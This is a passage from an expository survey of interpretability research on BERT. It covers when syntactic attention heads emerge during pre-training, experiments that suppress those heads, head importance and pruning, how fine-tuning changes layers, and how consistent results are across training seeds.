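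The loss on masked words fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy took off only after the syntactic heads had formed. Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding where a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$\arg\max_t\; \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

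If a score is 20, 21 and 35 at three successive measurements, it rises by 1 and then by 14, so the bend at the middle measurement is 14 − 1 = 13.

Sudden jumps can be artefacts of scoring answers as right or wrong, but these jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures, such as the attention weight on the correct word. They also remained when the researchers plotted progress against how far the model's weights had moved instead of the number of training steps.

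Other training runs provide similar evidence. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT-base models with different starting weights and differently shuffled training data, along with intermediate versions of five of them. In all five, syntactic attention had jumped and levelled off by step 20,000, slightly earlier than in Chen and colleagues' runs. The first intermediate versions are from step 20,000, so they can't be used to check whether syntactic attention improved before grammatical ability did.

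The syntactic score also uses only the best head for each relation, so a role could move from one head to another without changing the score. These results therefore show when a role appears in the model, but not when it appears in a particular head.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

The order of the two jumps doesn't prove that one causes the other. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss:

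$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \Big(\max_{h,l} \alpha^{h,l}_{i,j} + \max_{h,l} \alpha^{h,l}_{j,i}\Big)$$

The sum covers every pair of words with a direct grammatical link. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between them, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. Each maximum is over all heads and layers, so moving that attention to another head doesn't avoid the penalty.

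The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds:

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss on masked words | Average GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The model trained with a permanent penalty on syntactic attention still scored 67% on BLiMP, well above chance, so the results support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. They note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't improve grammar, and it made the other two scores much worse.

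The penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours. In the penalized model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Part of the seven-point loss on BLiMP could therefore come from poorer use of nearby context. Chen and colleagues accept that a structure closely associated with syntactic attention could be the cause. Penalizing unlinked word pairs at the same distances would help separate the effect of grammatical links from that of distance.

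The timing of the penalty also mattered. Under the penalty, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, and the model seemed to be learning to use more distant context instead. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000, before this change, made syntactic heads appear sooner and more strongly than usual, although the model's advantage faded with longer training. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models, and when the penalty lasted much longer, syntactic attention never jumped. Whether these heads form therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned.

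Among the 25 MultiBERTs, however, models with more accurate syntactic heads were no better at grammar or at predicting masked words. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention may only need to reach a threshold for grammar to improve. If all 25 models passed it, further differences in their syntactic attention might not matter.

### When heads become unequal

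A head can have a recognizable role without being important to the output, so role and importance have to be tracked separately during training. Michel and colleagues studied importance in a small German-to-English translation model. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they removed heads in order of their gradient scores and measured how much of that epoch's BLEU score remained.

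In the first two epochs, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From about epoch 10, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score. For a model that scores 30 BLEU, that is still a noticeable loss of 3 to 4.5 points.

Michel and colleagues infer that training determines the important heads early, though not immediately. But their experiment re-ranks the heads after every epoch, so it shows when some heads become dispensable, not whether the same heads stay important from epoch 10 to epoch 40. The result from the earliest epochs could also mean that gradient scores measure importance poorly in a barely trained model, even if its heads already differ.

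### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from heads that already have roles, and these roles greatly improve performance. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base both from its pre-trained weights and from random ones. On SST-2, the pre-trained version scored 92% and the randomly initialized version scored 80.5%. On MNLI, they scored 78.6% and 61.0%.

Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's attention table before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most for six of the seven tasks. The exception was QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They conclude that the last two layers hold task-specific features, while earlier layers hold more basic information.

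Two of the tasks rely on the word-matching heads 4-1 and 2-12, which are in layers that fine-tuning changes much less than the last layers, so the larger change in the last layers doesn't show that they contribute most. Heads 4-1 and 2-12 probably learned to match words during pre-training, and later components learned to use their output during fine-tuning.

Comparing the layers' vectors gives a similar result. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is 1 if fine-tuning did not change the arrangement of the vectors. For MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in layer 11. For SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, the vectors stayed close to the original up to layer 7. For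 grammatical parsing, they began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

The researchers also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy didn't fall significantly until they froze the last two layers as well. The first ten layers can therefore keep their pre-trained weights, but the model may still depend on them heavily.

Fine-tuning also changes BERT's behaviour more on some texts than on others. The vectors for Wikipedia sentences stayed much closer to pre-trained BERT's vectors than those for text from the fine-tuning task did. Using Wikipedia sentences to test a fine-tuned head could therefore miss the change that matters for MNLI.

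Fine-tuning preserves most of BERT's linguistic information. Probes for eight linguistic properties scored 0.2 to 2.2 points lower after fine-tuning on MNLI, and several of these drops are no larger than the differences between repeated fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning for parsing improved the identification of phrase types by 4.4 points. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, also found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving the original arrangement of the vectors.

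Mickus and colleagues compared the shares of their four terms before and after fine-tuning in two models, one fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organizations and the other on a later version of SQuAD. In both, the input and bias terms supplied much less of the final vector after fine-tuning. The attention term's shares for individual tokens differed most from those in the original model. In the name-finding model, the changes were mainly in layer 8 and above. In the SQuAD model, the attention term also changed considerably in layer 1, so fine-tuning can change early layers too.

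The term that fine-tuning changed most did not show the largest gain in probe scores. Mickus and colleagues trained probes to find names in a different dataset, using one term at a time. Fine-tuning raised the average F1 score from 32.9 to 39.3 for the attention term and from 30.8 to 38.7 for the feed-forward term. The attention heads may have started to provide more useful information for the feed-forward blocks to process, but this comparison can't separate the two contributions.

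It is less clear how much fine-tuning changes the roles of individual heads. In Pande and colleagues' four fine-tuned models, the overlap between syntactic and local heads varied widely. All four started with the same pre-trained weights, so pre-training can't explain the variation, though differences in input length might explain some of it. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* used a coarser measure, the type of attention pattern, and found no considerable change between pre-trained and fine-tuned heads.

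### Important heads across tasks

If fine-tuning mostly puts existing heads to use, similar tasks should rely on similar heads. Using their attribution scores, Hao and colleagues found that heads important for one entailment-type task tended to be important for others, while the sentiment task relied on a different set.

However, the type of task doesn't reliably predict the overlap in surviving heads. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, MRPC and QQP had fewer heads in common after pruning than MRPC and MNLI did, even though MRPC and QQP both ask whether two texts mean the same thing. Some overlap may come from shared shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences have in common.

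Pre-training also seems to prepare many of the same weights for different tasks. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) prunes individual weights instead of heads, then trains the remaining ones from their pre-trained values. With 70% of the weights removed, the weights kept for predicting masked words scored 82.6% on MNLI, the same as those kept for MNLI itself, compared with 82.4% for the full model. At the highest level of pruning workable for each task, the weights kept for masked-word prediction matched the full model on five of ten tasks.

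### Retraining the discarded parts

A more direct test of whether a role belongs to particular heads is to keep only the heads that seemed unimportant and fine-tune again. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* did this in four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT-base on a task.
2. Remove the heads and feed-forward blocks with the lowest gradient scores, as long as the model keeps at least 90% of its performance.
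3. Select a set of parts for the test: the survivors, a random set of the same size, or the discarded parts.
4. Return the selected parts to their pre-trained weights and fine-tune them without the rest.

The accuracies below are averages over five runs. The full model scored 84% on MNLI and 93% on SST-2.

| Parts in the model | MNLI, before retraining | MNLI, after | SST-2, before retraining | SST-2, after |
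|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 76% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Random set | 64% | 79% | 69% | 89% |
| Discarded parts, topped up | 60% | 80% | 62% | 86% |

The choice of which parts to keep makes a large difference before retraining but almost none afterwards, even though the researchers made that choice using the same examples they used for testing, which should favour the parts they kept.

But the discarded set also contains some parts that survived pruning. Pruning usually left more than half of the model, so there were too few discarded parts to match the surviving set in size, and the researchers added randomly chosen survivors to make up the difference. If 60% of the parts survive, for example, the discarded set consists of the 40% that were pruned and another 20% from the survivors, so a third of it is survivors.

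A second experiment largely avoids this problem by using much smaller sets of parts. It compares the parts that survived in all five runs, usually 10% to 30% of the model, with equally small sets drawn from the parts least likely to survive and from other parts. CoLA tests how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, and STS-B tests how well it rates the similarity of two sentences. Both scores are correlations with human judgements, so 0 means no relationship.

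| Parts in the model, after retraining | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived in every run | 76% | 84% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Other parts | 75% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Least likely to survive | 77% | 83% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Which parts remain again hardly matters for MNLI and SST-2, but it matters a great deal for CoLA and STS-B. The paper emphasizes that on six of nine tasks the other sets did nearly as well as the consistent survivors, but the large gaps on CoLA and STS-B are just as informative. Both tasks have fewer than 11,000 training examples, far fewer than SST-2 or MNLI. With less data, fine-tuning may not be able to give unsuitable heads a new role. The tasks differ in other ways too, so retraining on a small sample of MNLI would test this explanation better.

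The parts that pruning discards still benefit from pre-training. A small set of the parts least likely to survive pruning scored 14 points higher on MNLI than a larger set with random starting weights, which reached only 63%. Pre-training evidently gives useful weights to many more heads than one fine-tuned model needs.

### Agreement between random seeds

The five runs all started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed in the starting weights of the classifier. If a task needs particular heads, each run should keep roughly the same ones. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $P$ for the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

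$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The nine tasks had values between 0.15 and 0.32. If half of the heads survive in each run, two runs will agree on about 50% of the heads by chance, and these values correspond to agreement on only 58% to 66%.

Most heads had similarly low gradient scores, so a small change in the classifier could determine which ones pruning removed. Some heads survived every time. The others resemble the heads in the two-head model, where either one is enough.

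A head's attention pattern can stay the same across fine-tuning runs even when its importance varies. For example, a head can link objects to their verbs in all five models but survive pruning in only two. Its role would then come from pre-training, while its importance would depend on the fine-tuning run and the order in which heads were removed.

### A particular head or the training recipe

Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and how the starting weights are set. The original BERT scored within the range of their 25 MultiBERTs on most benchmark tasks, but it beat all of them on QQP and did worse than all of them on SQuAD. Even the original BERT's accuracy on a task can therefore be unusual for the general procedure, partly because its training set-up differed slightly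 from that of the MultiBERTs.

The same distinction applies to heads. Researchers who want to know whether BERT's recipe produces direct-object heads can find the best such head in every MultiBERT, whatever its number, and average their accuracies:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{25} \sum_{s=1}^{25} \max_{h,l}\; \text{accuracy}_s(h, l)$$

Sellam and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the models and the test examples, with replacement, and recalculating the average each time. If they sampled only the test examples, they would be treating one model's peculiarities as properties of the training procedure.

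The evidence so far suggests that the pre-training recipe reliably produces syntactic heads. They appeared in all three of Chen and colleagues' runs and in the five MultiBERTs with intermediate versions. If these eight runs count as samples from one recipe, we can be 95% confident that at least 69% of runs would produce such heads. Finding them in all 25 MultiBERTs would raise that figure to 89%. Some measurements of whole layers also repeat well, such as the mixing ratio, which Kobayashi and colleagues found stable across 25 seeds.

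Changing how a model is trained or built can remove a role altogether. Chen and colleagues did this by penalizing syntactic attention, and the gates in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* did it by preventing attention sinks.

A syntactic role is best attributed to the training recipe, but which head performs it depends on the training run. For example, the finding that head 8-10 identifies direct objects applies to the BERT that Google released in 2018. In a model from another run, a researcher would have to search for the head again. Checking whether a fine-tuned model depends on that head would take a separate test.
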